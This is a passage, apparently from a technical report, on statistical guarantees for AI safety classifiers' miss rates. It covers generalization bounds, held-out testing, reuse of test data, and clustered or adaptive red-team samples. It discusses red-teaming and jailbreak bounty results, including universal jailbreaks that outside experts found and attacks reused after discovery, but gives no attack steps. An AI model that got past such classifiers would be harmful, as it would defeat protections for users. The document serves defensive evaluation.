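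The guarantee is also weaker than a certificate, because it limits the average gap over samples and the developer has only one sample. Asadi and colleagues extend the bound to the average absolute gap by adding $\ln2$ to each information term. Markov's inequality converts this into a bound that holds with 95% confidence but is 20 times as large, so 1 point becomes 20. A variant that uses conditional mutual information, which is always finite, assumes $2n$ labelled exchanges and a classifier trained on a random half of them. Its high-probability versions bound the error on the other half and not the true error, as Bazinet and colleagues note, and a developer with labels for that half can count those errors directly.

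### Bounds that give usable numbers

The PAC-Bayes and compression bounds that give values below 100% mostly work at a single scale. In a compression bound, a classifier's prior probability halves with every bit in its description, so a classifier that takes $C$ bits to describe adds about $C\ln2$ nats to the complexity term. Developers can make $C$ small by rounding the classifier's weights coarsely or training very few of them.

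The closest published case to a safety classifier is a prompt that asks Gemini 2.0 Flash whether a comment is hate speech. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) treats prompts as the hypothesis class and uses a language model's probability for each prompt as the prior. A search that minimised the bound found "Is this hate speech?", which has a divergence of only 17 nats. The bound on its error was 46.8% at 90% confidence, and its test error was 11.2%. A longer prompt, which the search had optimised for accuracy, had a divergence of 83 nats and a bound of at least 95%. The paper reports a sample size of 160, but the formula it cites gives a bound of 61% for that size and 46.8% only for about 250 examples. The bound covers overall error, so it would not limit the miss rate on its own.

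Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, certify a much larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, after training it on tasks with automatically checkable answers. They first trained an ordinary adapter, then trained a far smaller one to imitate it. The smaller adapter builds each weight update from 16 trainable numbers, which they rounded to five levels. The bound depends only on this final adapter, so the size of the ordinary one doesn't affect it. The small adapters kept 84 to 97% of the ordinary adapters' accuracy, and at 95% confidence the certified accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy.

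These results required between 439,000 and 2.5 million training prompts. In the three smaller domains, the term for the adapter's description length was 7 to 8 points. As an illustration, the same term for an adapter of the same size would be 55 to 68 points with 7,000 exchanges, or 15 to 18 points with 100,000. Zhu and colleagues also state that the guarantee fails if deployment data come from a different distribution.

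Bazinet and colleagues certify a network without compressing it. They train a simpler surrogate that has a good bound, then add a bound on how often the two models disagree on fresh unlabelled data. They apply this to image classifiers, and to DistilBERT and GPT-2 on product reviews. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate based on nearest neighbours and lists earlier results for comparison, including a PAC-Bayes bound of about 2.3% on handwritten digits by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021), for a network with random noise in its weights.

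| Certified model | Task | Labelled examples | Bound on error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small adapter for Qwen3.5-4B (Zhu and colleagues) | Maths, programming, general knowledge, database queries | 439,000 to 2.5 million | 6–11 points above measured error | varies by task |
| ResNet-18 (Bazinet and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 17.4% | 5.8% |
| Prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash (Madras and colleagues) | Hate speech | about 160 to 250 | 46.8% | 11.2% |
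| Noisy network (Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues) | Handwritten digits | 60,000 | about 2.3% | about 1.4% |

The bounds are looser for language modelling itself. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a loss of 6.43 bits per token for Gemma-2B and a bound of 13.60, compared with 17.97 for uniform guessing. For GPT-2 Small, the loss is 7.37 and the bound is 14.84, just below the 15.62 for guessing. With 32,000 calibration examples instead of 200,000, the GPT-2 bound rises to 20.11 and is vacuous.

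Chaining would probably make most of these bounds worse. A coarsely rounded model has few fine digits, so even a coarse cell may carry most of the model's information about $S$. If the coarsest cell carries all of it, every level of the chained sum contains the same $I(W;S)$, and the total is $3\sqrt2\,\sqrt{I(W;S)/n}$, six times the plain bound. Chaining helps when most of the information lies in digits that barely affect the loss, and rounding has already removed those digits.

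Certifying a safety classifier's miss rate with the surrogate method requires the rate of disagreement on harmful exchanges. The method is appealing because unlabelled traffic is plentiful, but someone has to identify the harmful exchanges before that rate can be measured. The developer can then run the original classifier on those exchanges and count its misses directly.

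## Held-out data and choices made on the test set

Counting misses on new exchanges works for any classifier, however the developer built it. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, describes this as a protocol between a learner and a verifier. The learner commits to a classifier before the verifier draws the examples and counts the errors. The bound has to cover only that one classifier, so it doesn't depend on a hypothesis class or on the classifier's depth, norms or number of weights.

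The classifier can be a two-stage system with a probe and a fine-tuned language model, as long as the developer tests the same system that will run. Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can act as jailbreaks, and a bound computed on the classifier alone would not cover these bugs. They also tested their probes only on exchanges of up to 20,000 tokens, so a certificate from these data would not apply to longer conversations.

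### Exact binomial bounds

Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every true miss rate, including 50%, where the number of misses varies most. Near 1.4% it varies much less. On $n$ independent exchanges the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and we can use that distribution directly. If the classifier missed $k$ exchanges, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the largest miss rate at which $k$ or fewer misses would still have probability at least $\delta$:

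$$\bar p=\max\Big\{p:\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom nj p^j(1-p)^{n-j}\ge\delta\Big\}.$$

This bound falls below the true miss rate only if the count lands in the lowest part of its distribution, which has probability at most $\delta$. Langford calls the bound "essentially, perfectly tight" because its failure probability reaches $\delta$ when the classifier's true error is large enough.

A looser version avoids the binomial sum. Write $q$ for the observed miss rate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true miss rate $p$ is either below $q$ or satisfies

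$$q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\le\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n.$$

The left-hand side is the relative entropy between two coins with biases $q$ and $p$. The table gives illustrative certificates at 95% confidence for 98 misses in 7,000 independent exchanges, a miss rate of 1.4%.

| Bound | Certified miss rate under $Q$ |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 2.86% |
| Relative entropy | 1.77% |
| Exact binomial | 1.65% |

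A further simplification explains the difference:

$$p\le q+\sqrt{\frac{2q\ln(1/\delta)}n}+\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}n.$$

The main term now contains $\sqrt q$, so the margin shrinks along with the miss rate. This formula gives 1.83%.

Many developers instead report the observed error rate plus or minus two standard errors. Langford computed such intervals for decision trees on standard datasets and found some that extended below 0 or above 1. When the classifier makes no errors on the test set, the interval has zero width, which would mean that a finite sample had determined the true error rate exactly.

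The classifier can't learn from held-out examples. Langford describes this loss as very severe for some learning problems, but it may be small for probes. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probes on about a quarter of their exchange data and found that more examples did not help.

### Zero observed misses

If the classifier misses nothing, the exact bound is $1-\delta^{1/n}$, which is at most $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. At 95% confidence $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3, so the bound is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 7,000 exchanges, this bound certifies a miss rate of 0.043%, where Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.5%. Certifying 0.1% takes about 3,000 exchanges without a miss. One miss raises the 3 in the numerator to 4.7, and a second raises it to 6.3.

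The developer must fix the sample size beforehand and count every batch. For example, suppose the true miss rate is slightly above 0.1%. A batch of 3,000 exchanges then contains no misses about 5% of the time, which is the failure rate that 95% confidence allows. But a developer who draws new batches until one is clean will find one within 20 batches about 64% of the time. Confidence sequences are bounds that hold at every sample size at once, so the developer can check results as they arrive and stop at any point.

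### Choosing a threshold

A developer who sees a disappointing miss rate will usually want to move the threshold. For a fixed score, the miss rate at threshold $t$ is the probability $F(t)$ that a harmful exchange scores below $t$, and the test set gives an observed curve $\hat F_n(t)$. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with the constant that Pascal Massart proved in 1990, covers the whole curve:

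$$\Pr\Big[\sup_t\big|F(t)-\hat F_n(t)\big|\ge\varepsilon\Big]\le2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 7,000 exchanges and 95% confidence, the observed curve is within 1.6 points of the true one at every threshold. If only an upper bound is needed, the factor of 2 disappears and the margin is 1.5 points, the same as Hoeffding's margin for one threshold.

This works because thresholds are ordered. Replacing each score $s$ by $F(s)$ turns any continuous distribution of scores into the uniform one, so the largest gap has the same distribution for every scoring model. For large $n$, that gap times $\sqrt n$ has approximately the same distribution as the highest point of a Brownian bridge, a continuous random path that returns to its starting level. The path rises above $x$ with probability exactly $e^{-2x^2}$.

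However, the margin is the same at every threshold, so at an observed miss rate of 1.4% the one-sided version certifies only that the true rate is at most 2.9%. If the developer decides beforehand how many misses to allow, the exact bound applies without a penalty. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the 99th lowest score among 7,000 harmful exchanges, so that exactly 98 fall below it. The true miss rate at that threshold has the same distribution as the 99th smallest of 7,000 uniform random numbers. The 95% point of this distribution is the Clopper–Pearson bound, 1.65%, even though the developer chose the threshold on the same data.

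The same reasoning applies to false positives. As an illustration, if the calibration to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat used 100,000 independent conversations and the classifier flagged 100 of them, the true false-positive rate on such conversations would be at most 0.12%. Choosing the thresholds does not increase the bound on misses, because they were chosen using WildChat and not the red-team exchanges.

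### Choosing among classifiers

However, Cunningham and colleagues tuned the ensembles on the test set. For each pair of classifiers with scores $z_1$ and $z_2$, they chose the weight $\alpha$ in $\alpha z_1+(1-\alpha)z_2$ that minimised attack success. They also compared loss functions and amounts of smoothing on their red-team data.

For $N$ candidates fixed in advance, applying the union bound means computing the exact bound with $\delta/N$ in place of $\delta$. The illustrative figures below still use 98 misses in 7,000, although the best ensemble had a lower observed miss rate than the probe.

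| Choice made on the test set | Certified miss rate under $Q$ |
|---|---|
| None | 1.65% |
| Best of 20 variants | 1.8% |
| Best of 101 weights (0, 0.01, …, 1) | 1.9% |
| Best of a million candidates | 2.3% |
| Any weight with any threshold | 3.5% |

A million candidates add less than a point. With Hoeffding's inequality, the certificate for a million was 4.9%.

The last row of the table covers a weight that can take any value, and it also allows any threshold, because Cunningham and colleagues recalibrated the threshold for each ensemble. We first need to count the possible sets of misses. At $\alpha=0$ the exchanges have some ranking by score, and a threshold can cut it in $n+1$ places. As $\alpha$ rises to 1, the ranking changes only when two exchanges swap places. The difference between their scores is linear in $\alpha$, so each pair swaps at most once, and each swap creates at most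 one new set of misses. The total is at most

$$1+n+\frac{n(n-1)}2,$$

or about 24.5 million for 7,000 exchanges. The class has VC dimension 2.

Symmetrisation with a second sample requires the count for $2n$ exchanges, which is $N_{2n}\approx98$ million. The relative form of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound, which like the exact bound allows for the smaller fluctuations at low miss rates, then gives for every weight and threshold

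$$R_Q(f)-\hat R_S(f)\le2\sqrt{R_Q(f)\,\frac{\ln N_{2n}+\ln(4/\delta)}n}.$$

Solving for $R_Q(f)$ gives the 3.5%. The ordinary Rademacher bound, with the same number of patterns on the sample, would give 9.8%. Uniform convergence is useful for these infinite classes because they have one or two free parameters, while a probe has thousands.

Rounding the weight loosens the certificate even less, as the third row shows. With Langford's Occam's razor bound, the developer can also divide the error probability unequally among the candidates, provided they fix the division before testing. If they give half of it to equal weighting and spread the rest over the other 100 weights, the certificate is 1.7% for equal weighting and 2.0% for any other weight. Cunningham and colleagues found equal weighting close to optimal for the ensembles that included a probe, so they could have certified it while barely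 loosening the certificate.

The list has to include everything the developers tried, including variants they dropped and never reported.

### Reusing red-team data across retraining rounds

A developer who tests a classifier, retrains it in response to the result and tests it again on the same exchanges isn't choosing from a list fixed in advance, because each new classifier depends on the test set.

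Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated a mild case of reusing held-out data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign on both sets and was larger than one standard error on each. A simple vote among 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on the held-out set.

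The inflation occurred even though the held-out set had been used only to confirm attributes already selected on the training set. An illustrative hand calculation reproduces it. An attribute that passes the check has an average held-out correlation of about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.015. Over 500 attributes, these correlations add up to 7.6, while the noise in the vote has a standard deviation of 22.4. A normal variable with that mean and standard deviation is positive 63% of the time.

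One remedy is to limit what the developer learns from each test. If we fix the random numbers used in training, there are at most as many possible classifiers as possible feedback histories, so the union bound can run over those histories. Suppose a developer tests 20 classifiers in turn on the same 7,000 exchanges and learns only whether each passed. There are $2^{20}-1$ possible classifiers, about a million, so the certificate for 98 misses is 2.3%, as in the table. If the developer sees the exact number of misses each time, there are about $7{,}001^{19}$ possibilities and the relative-entropy bound gives 5.7% (both figures are illustrative). If the developer reads the missed attacks and writes training examples against them, the test set has in effect become training data, and there are far too many possible histories for a useful bound.

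*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies this kind of accounting to AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and check each change on the same benchmark. Its method, REUSE, reveals only whether a change passes and divides the error probability among all possible sequences of decisions.

Dwork and colleagues also propose adding noise. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, lets the analyst ask for the average of any function with values between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's errors. It compares the function's averages on the training and held-out sets. If they differ by less than a noisy threshold, it returns only the training average. Otherwise it returns the held-out average plus random noise and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The noise makes the answers differentially private, meaning that changing one held-out example barely alters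 the probability of any answer. This prevents the analyst from fitting the held-out set.

The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them concern functions that overfit. But the constants are so large that, for 20 questions with the smallest possible budget, 95% confidence and an accuracy of one percentage point, the theorem requires about 113 million held-out examples (illustrative). With 7,000 examples it guarantees nothing. Dwork and colleagues used less noise in their simulation than the proof needs and still prevented overfitting. They say they did not intend the proof's parameters for direct use. For a few dozen retraining rounds, counting feedback histories gives a much better certificate.

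Competition leaderboards have the same problem. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard that stays accurate when participants keep resubmitting, by publishing a new score only when it clearly improves on the participant's best so far. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that keeping the error within $\varepsilon$ takes about $M/\varepsilon^3$ examples for a participant with $M$ accounts. For one account and an error of one percentage point, that is a million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

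These guarantees are pessimistic for a well-meaning developer because, as *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026) explains, the theory treats the analyst as an attacker who is trying to overfit. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* cites several studies, including the ImageNet replication by Recht and colleagues, in which benchmark reuse caused less overfitting than the worst case allows. These results are reassuring about ordinary practice, but they don't certify a classifier's error. An automated search that keeps every change that improves the test score also resembles the theory's attacker more than a human team does.

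The simplest solution is to collect new data. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a procedure that freezes each candidate before collecting a fresh audit sample and divides the error probability among the candidates and metrics. For example, a developer can give round $i$ the share $\delta/(i(i+1))$, since these shares add up to at most $\delta$ over any number of rounds. In an illustrative case with 98 misses in 7,000 fresh exchanges, the certificate in round 20 is 2.0%, and the developer may study the earlier samples and train on them. Twenty rounds take 140,000 exchanges, but some of this collection is needed anyway, because a retrained classifier has to be tested against attacks designed for it.

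### Certificates from nearest neighbours

Cross-fitting allows the deployed network to train on all the labelled data. Göring and colleagues divide the training set into five folds. They train one network on each combination of four folds and a final network on everything. For a given fold, the error of the final network is at most the sum of three rates:

- the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier on the left-out fold, where distance is measured in the last hidden layer of the network that did not train on that fold;
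- how often this nearest-neighbour classifier disagrees with that network on the same fold;
- how often that network disagrees with the final one on new, unlabelled inputs.

Whenever the final network is wrong, at least one of these events must occur. Göring and colleagues apply a relative-entropy bound to the rate of each event and add the results, with a union bound over the folds and seven choices for the number of neighbours. The proof assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, but it assumes nothing about the network's size or norms.

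On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 had rates of 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, with a certificate of 12.4% and a test error of 4.3%. A ResNet-18 had a certificate of 13.0%, compared with the 17.4% that Bazinet and colleagues obtained for the same architecture. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-50 had a certificate of 44.6% and a test error of 19.4%.

The nearest-neighbour step makes the certificate looser. Because the left-out fold has labels, one could count the fold network's errors there and drop the first two terms. If that network were wrong on 5% of the fold, the certificate for the final network would be about 7% (illustrative). With labels for the 10,000 test images, counting the final network's errors directly would give about 4.6%. The three terms are useful for diagnosis. For example, a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 had a vacuous or nearly vacuous certificate, and all three rates were high,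 so the features were poor and the training was unstable. To certify a miss rate this way, a developer would still need fresh harmful exchanges for the third term.

The paper's most striking figures, 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 23.1% on ImageNet, come from a simpler setting. Göring and colleagues took frozen features from DINOv2, an image model pretrained without labels, stored 80% of the target data as reference points and tested on the rest. The second and third terms of the bound then disappear, leaving an ordinary held-out bound for a nearest-neighbour classifier. This bound does not cover a network's own output layer. It was nearly as tight for a randomly initialised ResNet-18, whose features gave an error of 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and a certificate of 65.8%, so the tightness here comes from held-out testing rather than good features.

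This version assumes the features are independent of the target sample. That is less certain for ImageNet, because the target images come from its validation set, which researchers routinely use to compare models during development.

Göring and colleagues also report certificates on ImageNet-V2, the replication by Recht and colleagues. These exceed the measured error by about 5.5 points, compared with 2.2 on ImageNet. Sample size explains the wider gap, although Göring and colleagues attribute it to harder data. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images, and their formula with a fifth of those as test images gives 43.0% for the best model, which is the figure they report. Both the reference and the test images came from ImageNet-V2, so this is a new held-out bound and not a guarantee carried over from the original ImageNet distribution.

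### Certified stability for heads on language-model embeddings

In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) train small networks to detect hate speech, a task close to safety classification. The networks use embeddings from language models such as Gemma-4-E2B, with 500 labelled tweets for training and 500 for validation. Their certificate rests on stability, meaning how much the trained classifier's loss can change when a training example is replaced. It can use a validation set, but it is not a held-out bound.

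The calculation tracks an interval for every weight throughout training. The intervals are wide enough to contain the result of training on any dataset that differs from the real one in at most $k$ examples. Passing an input through the network with these interval weights gives a range for the loss on that input, and the developer uses the validation set to estimate the average width of that range. Because the developer has seen only one training set, a final step discounts the stability of other datasets according to how many examples they change. With the default discount and 95% confidence, this step multiplies the bound by about 3.9 (illustrative).

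The method assumes that examples are independent and that the loss has a finite range over all the weights training could reach. The interval calculation checks the second assumption. The method does not require convexity or smoothness. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report guaranteed bounds that are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier ones. But the intervals widen with depth and longer training, so the method suits small heads better than fine-tuned language models.

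Like the mutual-information bounds, the main theorem limits only the average gap over training samples. In an appendix, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker give a looser bound for the classifier actually trained. With 500 training examples, this bound is at least 56 times the most the loss on any one input can vary across all possible training sets. The bound can be below 1 only if the loss varies by less than 0.018. Training would then have to produce almost the same classifier even if every label were reversed, which means the classifier would learn almost nothing from the data.

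The 500 validation tweets have labels, so counting the classifier's errors on them would give a bound on its true error. Hoeffding's inequality would put that bound 5.5 points above the observed rate, and the exact bound would be lower. The stability certificate is more useful for comparing training recipes, for example to see how gradient clipping limits the influence of individual examples.

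## Red-team samples that are clustered and adaptive

Held-out bounds treat every exchange as an independent draw from $Q$, but red-teaming violates this assumption. One person writes many similar attacks, often from a single template, so the exchanges come in clusters and the sample contains less information. Red-teamers also read each response before writing the next attack, so later exchanges depend on earlier ones. This dependence changes which miss rate a bound can cover.

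### Many attacks from one person

Suppose each red-teamer contributes $m$ exchanges, and let $p$ be the miss rate under $Q$. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is the correlation between misses on two exchanges from the same person. Each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of exchanges adds a covariance of $\rho\,p(1-p)$, so the number of misses for one person has variance

$$p(1-p)\,\big[m+m(m-1)\rho\big].$$

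If the exchanges were independent, the variance would be $mp(1-p)$. The ratio of the clustered variance to this one is the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) traces the design effect to Leslie Kish's work on surveys. The effective sample size is the number of exchanges divided by the design effect.

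Suppose 7,000 exchanges come from 100 people and $\rho=0.2$. The design effect is then $1+69\times0.2=14.8$, and the effective sample is about 470. Using 470 instead of 7,000 raises Hoeffding's margin from 1.5 to 5.6 percentage points. More attacks from the same people hardly help, because the effective sample can never exceed the number of people divided by $\rho$, which is 500 here. Spreading the same 7,000 exchanges over 200 people would raise the effective sample to about 900 and cut the margin to 4.1 points.

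The assumed correlation is not extreme. At a miss rate of 1.4%, it would arise if about 7 of the 100 people got past the classifier on 21% of their attempts and the others never did. On a different task, *Who Gets Named* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.258 among language-model responses to the same prompt. With about 20 responses per prompt, this correlation reduced the effective sample size from 2,400 to 407.

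Putting the effective sample size into Hoeffding's inequality is only a rule of thumb. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same warning about binomial bounds, because the design effect corrects a variance and those bounds apply only to a whole number of independent trials. Two cruder calculations are rigorous if the people are independent of one another and contribute equally. We can average each person's results and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the 100 averages, which gives a margin of 12.2 points whatever the value of $\rho$. Or we can use Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the variance. If $\rho$ is at most 0.2, then 98 misses in 7,000 give a certificate of 6.3%, compared with 1.65% from the exact binomial bound for independent exchanges.

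Clustering matters even more for a sample without misses. As an illustration, suppose the true miss rate is 0.1%. Then 7,000 independent exchanges have only a 0.09% chance of containing no misses. If miss rates instead vary between people according to a beta distribution with $\rho=0.2$, that chance is about 30%, and the certificate for a sample without misses rises from 0.043% to 0.25%. If a few people succeed on about a fifth of their attempts and everyone else always fails, the same $\rho$ gives a certificate of 0.6%. When misses are rare, a developer therefore needs to know how skill is distributed among attackers as well as $\rho$.

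In practice the developer has to estimate $\rho$ from the same people. Anglin simulated a classifier with an average recall of 90% on samples of 20 people with about 30 texts each. Nominal 95% intervals that used the effective sample size covered the true recall 93.0% of the time. Widening them to allow for the small number of people raised coverage to 94.7%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which use the products of scores within each cluster and so don't require a separate value of $\rho$. They rely on a normal approximation, so they describe uncertainty but don't provide a certificate.

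Published results often omit the information needed for these corrections. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples. The card doesn't report how many responses were harmful, so readers can bound the share of prompts that sometimes elicit a harmful response but not the share of responses that are harmful.

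### Attacks that depend on earlier responses

Suppose the classifier is fixed but the attackers learn as they go. Let $\ell_t$ be 1 if the classifier misses exchange $t$ and 0 otherwise. Let $p_t$ be the probability of a miss given everything before exchange $t$, and let $\bar p_n$ be the average of $p_1,\dots,p_n$. The running sum of $p_t-\ell_t$ is a martingale, meaning that its expected next change is zero whatever has happened so far.

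The proof of Hoeffding's inequality used independence only to split an expectation into $n$ factors. For a martingale, we can remove the factors one at a time, starting with the last. Given the history, the last factor has a conditional mean of at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$, then the same holds for the one before it, and so on. The result is the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality,

$$\Pr\big[\bar p_n-\hat R_S(f)\ge\varepsilon\big]\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

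The margin for 7,000 adaptive exchanges is therefore 1.5 points, the same as for independent ones. Clustering does not widen it, because each $p_t$ already depends on who is attacking and what they have tried. The margin is smaller than the 5.6 points estimated above because it applies to a different rate. The 5.6 points included the uncertainty from recruiting these 100 people and not others, whereas $\bar p_n$ is the average miss rate on attacks as these people came to generate them.

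Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, use the same kind of martingale to compare two forecasters without assuming anything about how the outcomes arise. An opponent may choose the probability of each outcome after seeing both forecasts, or fix the outcome outright. The analogous case in red-teaming is an attacker whose next message is determined by the history. If the guarded system is also deterministic, $p_t$ equals $\ell_t$, so $\bar p_n$ is the observed miss rate, and the inequality still holds but gives no information beyond the count.

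Red-teaming campaigns often end when someone finds a serious vulnerability, so the sample size depends on the results. Choe and Ramdas handle this with confidence sequences, which they derive from Ville's inequality: a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$. Applied to the exponential of the running sum, it gives, for any $\lambda>0$ chosen in advance and for all $t$ at once,

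$$\bar p_t-\hat R_t\le\frac\lambda8+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda t},$$

where $\hat R_t$ is the observed miss rate after $t$ exchanges. If we choose $\lambda$ to suit 7,000 exchanges, the margin is still 1.5 points there. It is 3.7 points after 1,750 exchanges, compared with 2.9 for a sample size fixed in advance (both illustrative).

These bounds do not cover attackers who come after the red-team campaign. Suppose a red team makes 6,900 attempts that each succeed with a probability of 0.1%, then discovers a method that works 90% of the time and uses it for the last 100. The average conditional miss rate is 1.4%, and the bound on it is correct. But that average combines the attempts made while searching for the method with those made using it. Someone who learns the method after deployment can skip the search and succeed on nine attempts out of ten.

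### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the production system. As an illustration, if the attempts were independent and equally likely to reveal a vulnerability, the exact binomial upper bound on that probability would be about 2.4 per 100,000 attempts at 95% confidence.

But the attempts were not independent. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last response, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared knowledge. The successful red-teamer needed 30 hours. If we divide the 1,736 hours of red-teaming into 58 campaigns of that length and treat them as independent, the upper limit on the success rate is 7.9% per campaign. At the observed rate of one in 58, a hundred new attackers of the same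 skill and patience would have an 82% chance of finding at least one such vulnerability. These figures are rough, since nobody planned the work as 58 separate campaigns, but they are closer to what a developer needs to know.

Reuse of a discovered attack can also raise the deployment miss rate far above the discovery rate. An attack counts as high-risk if it works at least 75% of the time. If 1% of harmful requests in deployment used an attack with that minimum success rate, those requests alone would produce a miss rate of 0.75%, about 300 times the limit of 2.4 per 100,000.

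In a real example, participants in the bounty programme made 569,000 attempts on the earlier two-stage system and found no universal jailbreak that answered all the target questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model. If those attempts were independent draws, they would imply a discovery rate of at most about 0.5 per 100,000. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The experts' attacks came from a different distribution, which more attempts by bounty participants would not have sampled.

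The counts are also too small to rank the systems reliably. Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system and one in the production system, which had about a third as many attempts. If both systems were equally robust and all attempts were independent, a split at least this favourable to the production system would occur about half the time. The same calculation comparing the production system with the last-generation system, which had 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, gives about 15%.

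Kaur adds that an unsuccessful campaign is informative only if the same procedure would usually break a weak system and usually fail against a strong one. If it breaks weak systems 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time, a failure is nine times as likely against a strong system. A fixed set of prompts that breaks the weak system on 0.1% of attempts and the strong one on 0.05% would need about 4,400 attempts without a break to provide the same evidence. If the procedure breaks both kinds of system equally often, its failure doesn't help distinguish them. Developers can estimate how often the procedure breaks weak systems by running it on a model known to be vulnerable, but Kaur finds that they almost never report this rate.

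### Generic chaining under weak dependence

The martingale bound covers one fixed classifier. If the developer trains on the red-team data, the bound must hold for every classifier in the class at once, but the symmetrisation described earlier needs independent exchanges.

Amorino, Brownlees and Ghosh prove a bound for dependent data in *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data*. They assume that the dependence fades with time, and measure it by the β-mixing coefficient $\beta(l)$. This coefficient measures how far the joint distribution of the past and of everything at least $l$ steps later is from what it would be if the two were independent. They also need two conditions on the losses:

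- The difference between the losses of two classifiers must have light enough tails, at a scale proportional to the distance between the classifiers. This is the usual requirement for chaining.
- When one exchange replaces another with the same distribution, the largest change in loss over the whole class must on average be no more than a measure of the distance between the two exchanges. The ramp loss of a linear probe satisfies this condition, because moving the activations by a distance $r$ changes the loss by at most $r/\gamma$ for every weight vector of length at most 1.

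The proof deals the exchanges out like cards. With $n$ exchanges and a chosen effective sample size $k$, it forms about $n/k$ subsequences, each containing about $k$ exchanges spaced $n/k$ steps apart. Exchanges this far apart are nearly independent, so a coupling argument replaces them with fully independent copies at a cost that depends on $\beta$. Generic chaining then applies to each subsequence separately. For bounded losses and any $u\ge2$, the result is that with probability at least $1-13\,(n/k)\,e^{-u}$,

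$$\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\Big|\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\big(g(Z_t)-\mathbb E\,g(Z_t)\big)\Big|\le C\,\big(1+\gamma_2(\mathcal G)\big)\sqrt{\frac uk}+C'\,\beta\Big(\Big\lfloor\frac n{k+1}\Big\rfloor\Big)^{\kappa}e^u.$$

Here $C$, $C'$ and $\kappa$ are positive constants that depend on the two conditions. Dependence makes the bound worse because the denominator contains $k$ instead of $n$, the failure probability grows by a factor of $n/k$, and there is an extra mixing term. A larger $k$ shrinks the chaining term but brings the exchanges in each subsequence closer together, which raises the mixing term.

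Clustering by person is the easy case. If 100 independent people attack one after another with 70 exchanges each, any two exchanges at least 70 steps apart come from different people. Then $\beta(70)=0$, and the mixing term is zero at $k=99$. The effective sample size is about the number of people, as in the calculation that averaged each person's results. For the linear probe with a classifier margin of 0.1, the complexity term was 0.24 with 7,000 independent exchanges. Dividing the exchanges into the same subsequences and applying the norm bound raises it to an illustrative 2.0, which makes the bound vacuous.

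Slowly fading dependence also greatly reduces the effective sample size. Amorino and colleagues apply their theorem to regression with $\beta(l)\le l^{-\zeta}$ for some $\zeta>4$, and choose $k=n^{(\zeta-4)/(\zeta+2)}$. With $\zeta=10$, for example, 100,000 observations count as about 316 independent ones. Their bound holds for every sample size and matches the standard rate for independent data with $k$ in place of $n$. They don't write out the constants, although one could recover them from the proofs.

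Red-team data may not satisfy the mixing assumption at all. If one red-teamer finds a working template early and shares it with the others, it will influence attacks thousands of exchanges later, and $\beta(l)$ won't approach zero during the campaign.

### Sequential Rademacher complexity

Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, describe a theory that allows any form of dependence, including an opponent who reacts to everything seen so far. Ordinary symmetrisation swaps an exchange with one from an imaginary second sample and leaves the other exchanges alone. With an adaptive attacker, swapping exchange 5 changes what the attacker sends as exchange 6. The theory therefore replaces the list of exchanges with a binary tree $\mathbf z$ of depth $n$. Each node holds an exchange, and the random signs determine the path, with $+1$ leading to the right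 and $-1$ to the left. The exchange at step $t$ is $\mathbf z_t(\sigma)$, which depends only on the signs before step $t$. The sequential Rademacher complexity is

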